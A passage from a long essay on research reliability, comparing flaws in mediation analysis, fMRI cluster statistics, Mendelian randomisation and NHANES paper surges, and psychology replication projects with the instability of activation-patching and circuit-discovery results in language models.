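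$$M = 0.5X + U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = U + \text{noise}$$

If ability and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the estimates of $a$ and $b$ will both be 0.5. The estimated indirect effect will be 0.25 and the estimated direct effect −0.25, though both effects are really zero. Adding more students narrows the margins of error but doesn't correct the estimates.

Users can't tell from the data which way the arrows point either. A diagram of three variables with an arrow between every pair reproduces the three correlations exactly, whichever way the arrows point. Confidence may raise marks, or students who do well may become confident, and both versions fit perfectly. A user who tries each template in turn and keeps the one with the largest indirect effect has learned nothing about which is right. This problem is as old as the method and also affects people who write the regressions by hand.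 But PROCESS automated the calculation and left users to justify the result, which takes knowledge of the subject that no menu provides.

Activation patching is also a form of mediation analysis. The prompt corresponds to the course, the activation is the mediator, and the logit difference corresponds to the exam mark. Patching meets the assumption that causes the trouble above, because the researcher sets the mediator directly, as if the psychologist could give one student another student's confidence and change nothing else beforehand. No hidden factor can explain the result, since the overwritten activation no longer depends on what came before it. The direction of causation is also certain, because later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single pass through the model. A probe has neither advantage because it only finds correlations, so its user is in much the same position as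 the psychologist with a questionnaire.

Even with patching, multiplying $a$ by $b$ works only if effects add up, and inside a language model they often may not. For example, two components might both carry the city of a landmark, with either one enough for the right answer. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings back the whole preference for Paris, so each has an effect of 1, and together they seem to explain 200% of the behaviour. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0. Both measurements are exact, but a researcher needs both to see that each component is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary.

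The mediator is also harder to identify in a model, because an activation can carry many kinds of information at once, whereas "confidence" is at least one thing. Copying the Eiffel Tower's activation onto the Colosseum's transfers the city, but perhaps also the country, the language and the fact that it is a tower. This is like raising students' confidence with a pill that also wakes them up. The patch changed the answer, but someone still has to find out which part of the patch was responsible. The patch may also have put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, in which case the result may not describe how the model normally works.

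### A shared assumption in brain-imaging software

Users of mediation analysis can at least think about the assumption, but the mistake in brain imaging was inside the software, where few users would have looked.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Analysis software often marks every voxel that passes a threshold, then calculates whether any cluster of neighbouring marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. This calculation requires a mathematical description of how random noise clumps together.

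Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three main fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, in *Cluster failure* (2016). They searched scans of resting people for the effects of a task no one had done, or for differences between random groups of healthy people, so any activation the software found was false. Across 3 million such analyses, the packages should have found false activation no more than 5% of the time. Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but tests of clusters did not. The team's preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reported false-positive rates of up to 60% for clusters.

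Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, trace the problem to two wrong assumptions in the calculations. One was that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell curve, and the other was that the noise is equally smooth all over the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more alike than a bell curve allows and the smoothness varies, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software calculated. The packages did much better with a strict first threshold (p = 0.001) than with a loose one (p = 0.01).

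Critics objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, but when Eklund and colleagues tried new ones, the false-positive rates did not fall. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* objected instead that the method fails only with a loose threshold and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known, but Eklund and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies, or 2,300, had used the loose threshold. In a commentary on the original paper, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans, which the 2016 test had left at its default of 2 millimetres.

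Some headline writers took the finding to mean that most fMRI research was wrong. Discover (2016) explained that this doesn't follow, because the share of false findings also depends on how many studies look for an effect that exists, as in Ioannidis's formula. With a 60% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real activity, six of 78 positive results would be false if there was real activity to find in 90 of 100 studies, and 54 of 62 if there was in only ten. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The authors asked the journal to remove the sentences that had encouraged the misreading. The journal at first refused, according to Discover, but a correction later appeared.

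The field had other problems besides faulty software. The 2015 preprint cites a sample of 241 recent fMRI papers, about 40% of which did not report correcting for the number of voxels tested. Those papers probably had worse false-positive rates than papers that relied on the cluster calculation. A good default would have helped them, provided the researchers left it on.

Shared software also made the repair easier. AFNI's developers added a more realistic description of the noise, and users of all three packages can now run a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to see how large the clusters get by chance. These changes didn't correct the papers already in print. But a single team was able to find the fault using public data, without repeating any published study. Someone could test a circuit-tracing website the same way, by running it on a network with random weights and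 counting how many convincing graphs it produces.

### Easy tools, open data and a flood of papers

The brain-imaging researchers would have done their studies anyway. Two other episodes in medicine show what can happen when a tool lets people produce new papers with almost no effort.

Mendelian randomisation uses genes to study causes. People inherit their genetic variants more or less by chance, so comparing people with different variants can stand in for an experiment. If people with variants that raise cholesterol also have more heart disease, cholesterol is probably a cause, since diet and income don't affect which variants a person inherits. In the "two-sample" version, a researcher takes the link between genes and cholesterol from one published study and the link between genes and heart disease from another. Public databases now hold thousands of such studies, and websites combine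 them on request.

Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024), in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, report that about 100 Mendelian randomisation papers came out each year a decade earlier, compared with more than 3,000 in 2023. They projected almost 5,000 for 2024. Most used the two-sample version. The journal that published their article was receiving about 60 such submissions a month. They advise editors to reject papers that contain only this kind of analysis, partly because anyone can already look up the results online in minutes.

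Many of these papers contain no mistake in the ordinary sense. A study may be "meaningless even if it is technically flawless", as *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* puts it, for example because the question made no sense. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, looked through the hundred or so most recent papers and found signs of low quality in the large majority. They can also see how people use a popular analysis platform, which had about 20,000 users in 2020 and 150,000 in 2025. The number of searches per user also rose steeply, and Hemani and colleagues suspect that some users keep searching until something is significant, in which case a journal editor would see only the final result.

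The second surge of papers used data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round and publishes the data. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

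Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link, and all but one of the links were different. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one large study and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, only 13 remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction counted only published links. The latest survey has more than 700 variables. If 700 variables were all unrelated to depression, about 35 would still be significant at the 5% level.

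Judging by their p-values, the 28 links seem to be a mixture of real correlations and false positives. Twelve have p-values below 0.001 and are almost certainly real as correlations, since 700 tests of pure noise would be expected to produce fewer than one value that low. Another 13 lie between 0.02 and 0.05, where most false positives fall.

There were also signs of forking paths. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of them studied the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues criticise the papers for not justifying their choice of years, though such a choice can be innocent.

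Repetition can make such findings look stronger than they are. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) reports 411 NHANES papers that covered the same factor and condition as at least one other. Six papers in one year linked a score for diet and lifestyle to kidney disease. All six drew on the same survey, so any fluke in its data could appear in all of them, and a reader might mistake the agreement for replication. Reruns of the same prompts on one public language model have the same weakness.

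Agreement between papers doesn't rule out a wrong interpretation either. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that reported a link between low vitamin D and depression, and a more careful analysis in which the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful one had two.

### Was it the tools?

Stender and colleagues give ease of use as a main reason for the surge of papers, and Suchak and colleagues point to data that software can download and analyze automatically. But the NHANES tools are packages for R and Python, so users must write at least a little code or have an AI system write it. Both surges of papers relied on a ready-made recipe that researchers could reuse by changing two variable names.

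A wider count suggests that easy access isn't enough to cause a surge in papers. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) tracked publications from 36 health datasets. Nine of them had far more papers in 2025 than their earlier trend would suggest, with a combined 23,005 papers, about 11,600 more than expected from that trend. But The Cancer Genome Atlas, which programs can query automatically, had fewer papers in 2025 than in 2022. Over the same period, the number of papers nearly tripled for a Chinese survey of older people that requires an application and has no automatic access. It grew eightfold for TriNetX, a collection of patient records open only to institutions with a licence.

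Paper mills, businesses that write papers and sell the authorship, are one rival explanation. Hemani and colleagues reproduce an advertisement from a company that offers Mendelian randomisation papers, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the literature comes from such companies. Formulaic papers could also come from newcomers who are learning a method by copying. Spick and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the papers alone whether they came from a paper mill or from many individuals using chatbots.

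Another explanation is that employers reward publication. Of the NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found, two of the 25 from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Hemani and colleagues describe strong pressure on staff in Chinese universities and hospitals to publish in international journals. They also warn that careful researchers in China may suffer most, because editors may dismiss their work unread. The pressure exists in other countries too. The growth in TriNetX papers was concentrated in the United States, particularly in medical schools.

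AI systems that write text probably made matters worse. Maupin and colleagues used chatbots to rewrite published NHANES papers, taking about two hours per manuscript, and a leading plagiarism checker flagged none of the results. The number of duplicate papers they found rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. But the timing doesn't fit AI as the sole cause. Single-factor NHANES papers had already jumped to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November. Papers using NHANES surged in 2023, by Spick and colleagues' measure, those using a database of drug side effects in 2024, and those using TriNetX in 2025. If writing had been the only obstacle, all three should have surged together. The staggered dates suggest instead that people discovered one dataset after another and applied a method that had already worked.

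Most likely, researchers wrote the papers because the tools made them easy to produce and publishing them helped their careers. The formula would transfer easily to interpretability, as "feature A drives behaviour B in model C", and an AI agent could fill in the blanks. Whether people would publish thousands of such papers depends largely on whether anyone rewards them for it.

The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have responded by no longer considering studies that rely on NHANES alone, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. This also shuts out good studies by people who have no other data. Easy tools had brought in researchers from more places. Hemani and colleagues count 62 countries that have contributed Mendelian randomisation papers, up from 45 in 2020. They also think automation has substantially reduced simple errors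 that had invalidated some earlier work, such as combining two datasets incorrectly.

Hemani and colleagues note that the flood of papers appears mostly in low-status journals, but the mistakes that reached doctors came from high-status ones. These journals published studies that used a new and complex form of Mendelian randomisation, and clinical guidelines then drew on them. Some of the studies suggested that more vitamin D would reduce deaths, which contradicted many randomised trials. Few reviewers could judge the method. When other researchers tried it on outcomes that vitamin D can't affect, the results implied that vitamin D changes people's age and chromosomal sex. One journal retracted its paper and replaced it with a version that found no effect, but by then the vitamin D papers had about ten times as many citations as the conventional studies that had been right.

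## Replication projects in psychology, and how far software was to blame

Surveys of published papers can show that researchers chose poor settings, but not how many of their conclusions were wrong. Estimating that requires repeating the studies with new data. Psychologists started doing this on a large scale in the early 2010s, and the results are the main reason people talk about a replication crisis.

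### Half the findings or fewer held up

The best-known project is the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which 270 authors repeated 100 studies published in three leading journals in 2008. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered the plans publicly before running the studies. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have been statistically significant. Only 35 of the 97 (36%) were, and the replications' effects were on average half the size of the originals. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

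The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers took part (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For the replication part, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). About 49% of the papers replicated, and the rate was the same for psychology alone. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

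A different SCORE team tried to reproduce published numbers from the original data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the team usually succeeded when authors had shared their data and code, but most papers still come without them.

### The rate depends on what counts as success

The replication rates above use the simplest definition of success, that the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The same study can succeed by one definition and fail by another. Suppose an original study of 57 people reports a correlation of 0.40. One team repeats it with 300 people and finds 0.15, which is significant. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the new data, runs from 0.04 to 0.26, so 0.40 looks far too high. Another team repeats the study with 50 people and finds 0.20. This isn't significant,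 but its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.45 and includes the original value. The larger replication succeeds by the simplest definition but fails if success means that the interval includes the original value, and the smaller one does the reverse. If either team pools its data with the original, the combined result is significant.

The two big projects show the same pattern:

| Definition of success | Open Science Collaboration | Tyner and colleagues |
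|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant, in the same direction | 36% | 49% |
| The replication's confidence interval includes the original effect | 47% | 29% |
| The original and replication are significant when combined | 68% | 75% |

The newer project had better results than the older one by the first definition but worse results by the second. This is probably because its replications had larger samples, with a median of 545 compared with about 70. A larger sample gives a narrower interval, which makes a small effect easier to detect but is less likely to include an exaggerated original estimate. Combining each replication with its original study gives the highest success rates because it counts the original evidence again. This is fair only if the original wasn't selected for its positive result.

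Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of successful replication on largely the same evidence, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Anyone who predicts a replication crisis in interpretability should therefore define successful replication in advance.

They also warn against reading too much into a single failed replication, which can be due to chance or to a relevant difference in the new setting.

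### Experts with the same data

Replication projects collect new data or use a different existing dataset, so their results mix the effects of chance with those of analysis. Other projects isolate the analysis by giving many teams the same data and question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Each team chose its own statistical model and control variables, such as the player's position or age, and the teams used 21 different combinations of these variables. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant link. The estimated odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

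That range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The three most extreme estimates were among the least precise, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Without those three, the estimates lie between 0.96 and 1.71. A reader who saw only one of the 29 analyses would still have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing a null result.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analyzed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the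 majority, where the maximum is 50%.

The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were more alike than their yes-or-no answers, and teams with similar maps drew different conclusions. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found significant activity in some part of the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses.

Both projects used a single complicated dataset, which may have given analysts unusually many choices. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), which was part of SCORE, covers a broader sample of 100 published studies, each reanalyzed by at least five people. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34% of the studies, all the reanalysts agreed with the original. That figure would have been at most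 22% if each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies.

Ease of use can't explain these disagreements, because the analysts were not beginners. In the red-card project, 62% of them had a doctorate, and 69 of the 70 brain-imaging teams had published such research before. Silberzahn and colleagues found that results varied about as much among the most qualified teams as among the others. The analysts' ratings of the quality of each other's methods didn't explain the variation either. Aczel and colleagues found no clear link between agreement and self-rated expertise.

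However, none of these projects included a group of novices, who might have disagreed even more. Experience does seem to matter in at least one kind of brain imaging, as the title of *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* indicates. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) attributes part of the disagreement between experts to three pitfalls that analysts could learn to avoid. Even so, restricting interpretability tools to programmers would probably leave much of this kind of disagreement in place.

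### Small samples, selection and flexible analysis

Small samples and selective publication could have produced many of the failures on their own. The median original study in the 2015 project had about 56 participants. If the true correlation is 0.20, about the average in the replications, a study of that size has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. At that size, a correlation has to reach 0.26 to be significant, so any study that detects the effect will overestimate it. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimates will be too high even if every researcher is honest and runs one planned test.

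The evidence of selection is strong. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, studies with a 30% chance of a positive result could not produce one 97% of the time. Tyner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the claims in a wider set of 200 social-science papers were significant. We can't tell from these figures whether researchers left negative results unpublished or reanalyzed the data until the results were positive.

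The evidence on sample size is less clear. In the 2015 project, findings from larger studies replicated slightly less often. This may be because cognitive psychologists often test each person under several conditions, which can reveal an effect with few participants. Larger samples evidently didn't ensure replication in SCORE, where the original studies had a median sample of 206 and only about half of the papers replicated.

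The reanalyses provide some of the best evidence of flexible analysis. Aczel and colleagues found that the median difference between groups was 0.43 standard deviations in the original papers and 0.35 in the reanalyses. Both used the same data, so sampling luck can't explain the gap. The original authors may have preferred analyses that gave larger effects, though the reanalysts may equally have leaned towards smaller ones.

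Weak theory is a plausible cause that researchers have tested less. Aczel and colleagues suspect that vaguely worded hypotheses contributed to the disagreement between analysts, but they couldn't test this. They found that nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, which usually leave analysts more variables to choose between.

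### What is left for software

Many psychologists blame their statistics packages, at least partly. R-bloggers' *R as a cure for 'mindless statistics'?* (2011) argues that SPSS lets people use a few ready-made functions without thinking about the concepts behind them. The complaint refers to the "null ritual", a term from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's *Mindless statistics* (2004). In this ritual, researchers set up a hypothesis of no effect without specifying their own, reject it at the 5% level, count this as support for their idea, and do the same every time.

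The timing doesn't fit software as the origin of this habit. Gigerenzer (2016) traces it to writers of bestselling textbooks from the 1940s onwards, more than 20 years before SPSS appeared. *SPSS as an ‘inscription device’* recounts that researchers had to learn the programming language Fortran and write their own programs until such packages existed. Psychologists then used SPSS for over 40 years before the replication crisis became widely known.

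That delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem can exist for decades before anyone measures it. Nobody has a replication rate for 1960s psychology to compare with later rates. Findings may have been more reliable when each extra analysis took days, or just as unreliable.

Comparing fields is more informative, though not decisive. Economists usually write scripts for their analyses, but only 42.5% of the economics papers in SCORE replicated, against 49% in psychology. With only 24 economics papers, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two fields differ in their data and methods. Still, there is no sign that writing code protected the economists. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Highs and lows on the road out of the replication crisis* (2024), Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, points out that researchers in almost every field face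 pressure to publish and select which results to publish. But he doesn't think that evidence from one field settles how serious the problem is in another.

The best argument for blaming software is that it made searching for a significant result so easy. A psychologist working by hand would have hesitated before running a fourth analysis, whereas an SPSS user could run one in a few clicks. On this view, the ritual of significance testing existed before the software but couldn't do as much damage.

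Packages can also affect results directly. In the brain-imaging project, the odds of a significant finding were 6.69 times as high for teams that used FSL as for teams that used SPM. If 20% of the SPM teams had reported a significant finding, about 63% of the FSL teams would have done so. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues checked this difference by resampling, the support for it was inconsistent. Changing the package also does not always change the result. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports that one study of the brain's electrical activity held up when the package changed.

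The opposing argument is that software only made it easier to do what journals and employers already rewarded. A psychologist with a desk calculator could leave a failed study unpublished as easily as one with SPSS. Small samples were attractive because recruiting participants took money and time, and statistics packages did not change that. Experts who used a wide variety of software and had no need for a positive result still disagreed about the same data.

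This second argument is a more convincing explanation of how the crisis began. It doesn't show that easy analysis was harmless, because easy tools and career rewards can reinforce each other, as they probably did in the surge of NHANES papers. Measuring software's contribution would require comparing the replication rates of papers that used menu-based software with those of papers that used code, matched for topic and sample size. Neither the Open Science Collaboration nor Tyner and colleagues did this.

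### Signs of improvement

If psychology has become more reliable while its software has stayed easy to use, that would also suggest that easy software alone doesn't cause a crisis. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recent studies chosen at random from top psychology journals, has some encouraging results. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals*, updated in May 2026, reports that 10 of the first 12 studies (83%) mostly or completely replicated, whereas the psychologists surveyed beforehand had expected 55%.

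The team found no clear case of p-hacking, the use of flexible analysis, deliberately or not, to reach statistical significance. It attributed one of the two failed replications to the replication's low statistical power and the other to an unusual sample in the original study. It concluded that p-hacking may now be much less common than it was 15 years ago, perhaps because researchers share more data, preregister more studies and know more about the problem.

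Twelve studies are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the replication rate runs from about 52% to 98%, so it includes the 55% the psychologists predicted. If 40% of papers involved serious p-hacking, the chance of finding none in 12 would be $0.6^{12}$, or 0.2%. But if 20% did, the chance would be 7%, even if the team recognised every case. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend in replication rates between 2009 and 2018, although their data end before many of the reforms could have had much effect. In his 2024 interview, Nosek said he thought science had probably become more robust, but called this "pretty speculative".

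Clearer Thinking also found problems in the 12 papers. Eight contained errors or imprecise descriptions, which were major in three. Seven overstated the importance of their findings, most often by generalising too far or neglecting other plausible explanations. A paper can have either fault and still replicate fully.

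## Activation patching repeated under different defensible settings

In interpretability, one researcher can measure how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, because a program can apply every combination of settings to the same model. Psychologists needed dozens of teams to do something similar. In this method, called multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the choices a competent analyst could defend, runs all the combinations, and reports how much the conclusion varies. If almost every combination leads to the same conclusion, it hardly matters which one a tool uses by default.

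A multiverse analysis can't identify the right combination of settings, and its result depends on which options researchers include. They will find more disagreement if they include strange options and less if they leave out awkward ones. The options also have to be different ways of answering the same question, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### Tests of one setting at a time

Researchers have known for several years that patching results depend on the settings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt about a fact. One swaps the name, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example. The other keeps the words but adds random noise to the vectors that represent them. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. With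 swapped names, the peak almost disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training.

The metric also mattered. When they swapped names, the last token of the subject's name had 4.3 times as much effect as the middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.2 times as much when measured by the logit difference. They recommend swapping names and using the logit difference, partly because a probability can't fall below zero. If the corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to almost nothing, measuring probability can't reveal a component that pushes the model away from that answer.

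Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested circuits that had already been identified. The most studied one is in GPT-2 small, for a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, overwriting those activations to remove the information they carry, and measure how much of the model's preference for "Mary" remains. The original paper on this circuit had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied details such as whether to overwrite whole components or single connections, and some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

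They also found that some of this disagreement isn't error, because two different circuits can both be correct under different definitions of the task. One of their test models was a tiny network compiled from a known program, in which one connection carried only the position of each token. Overwriting that connection with zeros destroys the information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. But if it is overwritten with the value from another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every prompt, and the connection can be left out.

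### Seven choices at once

Mahale tested combinations of seven such choices, again in GPT-2 small and on the task with John and Mary. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and 12 MLPs, which process each position separately. Counting the input and output, 32,491 connections link these components. Patching every connection would take a very large number of runs, so the software quickly estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. A metric and a threshold then determine how many connections the circuit keeps, from 10 to 10,000.

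Every option came from a published implementation. There were 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, because some ablation methods don't use a corrupted prompt. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every attempt, which left

$$6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$$

specifications, as Mahale calls the complete sets of choices. The other factors are the four metrics, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random seeds. Of these specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit.

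Mahale compared the circuits by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has connections a, b, c and d, and another has c, d, e and f, they share two of the six connections found in either circuit, so their overlap is 33%. If the second circuit has 100 connections, including all four from the first, the overlap is only 4%, although the circuits don't conflict.

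A fixed program also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement gives the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$, then

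$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose three of five specifications yield "early layers" and two yield "late layers". Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late". The other six disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. The formula gives the same rate, $1 - (6 + 2)/20 = 0.6$.

In the full study, the statement differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Nine different statements appeared, and the most common one accounted for 41.1% of specifications, below the 80% required by Mahale's loosest standard for filing a statement. Even the vaguest type of statement, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

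Agreeing on any single choice in advance would not have helped much:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if everyone picks the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Metric used to judge the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring connections | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

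### How much of the disagreement is about size

The 73.2% and the 4% overstate how much the circuits contradict each other, because the circuits differ so much in size. By the sizes that Mahale lists, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. In those pairs, the overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

Circuit size also affects the statements. The two most common, "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), may both be accurate, although Mahale considers them contradictory. The few strongest connections could be in late layers while most of the weaker ones are in early layers, in which case a small circuit and a large one would lead to different statements about the same model. A reader who saw only one of the statements would still be misled.

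Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the part of the model, and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens, but it averages two very different groups of circuits. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. They never differed at 5,000 or 10,000 connections, but a circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the model, so it explains very little.

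Equal-sized circuits were more stable than chance. Their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for circuits of equal size that Mahale drew at random for the same type of statement. The methods are therefore detecting something about the model. Real circuits kept this advantage up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits agreed with each other more often than real ones did, but only because that many random connections touch nearly every component and lead to the same statement each time.

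A more serious limitation is that 52.3% of specifications were discarded because no circuit passed the threshold, and these losses were uneven across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, lost 0.3% of its specifications, whereas the logit difference lost 67.9%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits and more than three quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4% flip rate in the table. A tool that used only the logit difference could have a much higher or lower flip rate.

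The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale, who preregistered the analysis, has planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The tiny network that Miller and colleagues tested gives reason to doubt that all 15,840 specifications address the same question. If replacing activations with zeros defines a different task from replacing them with values from another prompt, some of the flips are correct answers to different questions. The flip rate would then not be an error rate, although someone who reads only "late layers" in a paper could still be misled.

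### Different prompts and different estimates

Even with good settings, effects would still vary between prompts. For exact effects, this variation was often about half the mean. Méloux and colleagues found that it was often larger than the mean for the fast estimates that most circuit software uses. An analyst using these estimates needs at least four times as many prompts to measure an average effect with the same relative precision.

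Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but the software can amplify what remains when it applies a cut-off to decide which connections to include. A tiny change in score can then add or remove a connection. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. They used three tasks: the one with John and Mary, matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, and completing a range of years with a later year.

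Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, drawing from the original set and allowing repeats. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 56%. The overlap was 79% when they generated new sets of prompts and 80% when they paraphrased the prompts. It was probably lower under resampling because each resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 80%.

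Overlap varied widely around these averages, depending on the task and model. On the verb task, GPT-2 small produced the same circuit every time. On the task with years, one version of Llama had an overlap of 33%. It is therefore too strong to claim that circuits are unstable in general, but nobody could have known in advance which of these cases would be the stable one.

Changing the method made a bigger difference than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations per task on the instruction-tuned version of Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical one. The circuits with the lowest overlap were tiny, and the overlap was three connections out of 35 (8.6%) on the task with years and one out of 14 (7.1%) on the task with John and Mary.

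On the task with years, both circuits gave a different answer from the full model about 20% of the time, so they matched it equally well despite having almost no connections in common. On the task with John and Mary, the circuits differed from the model at least 69% of the time. Neither was a good explanation, so the difference between them is weak evidence about how stable good explanations are.

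The methods did largely leave out the same connections. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for the task with years in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. A paper's findings would probably hold under different settings if it claimed only those seven connections, but not if it described a whole circuit.

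### Could different circuits be the same mechanism?

The disagreement would matter less if all these circuits were partial views of one mechanism, because they could then differ without contradicting each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence for this view.

Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task. The prompt lists unrelated words, then repeats the first few, and the model has to continue with the word that came next the first time. The rule stayed the same, but they varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 37% on average, which is close to the 39% overlap between two circuits for the same frequency found from separate samples of words. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore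 weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

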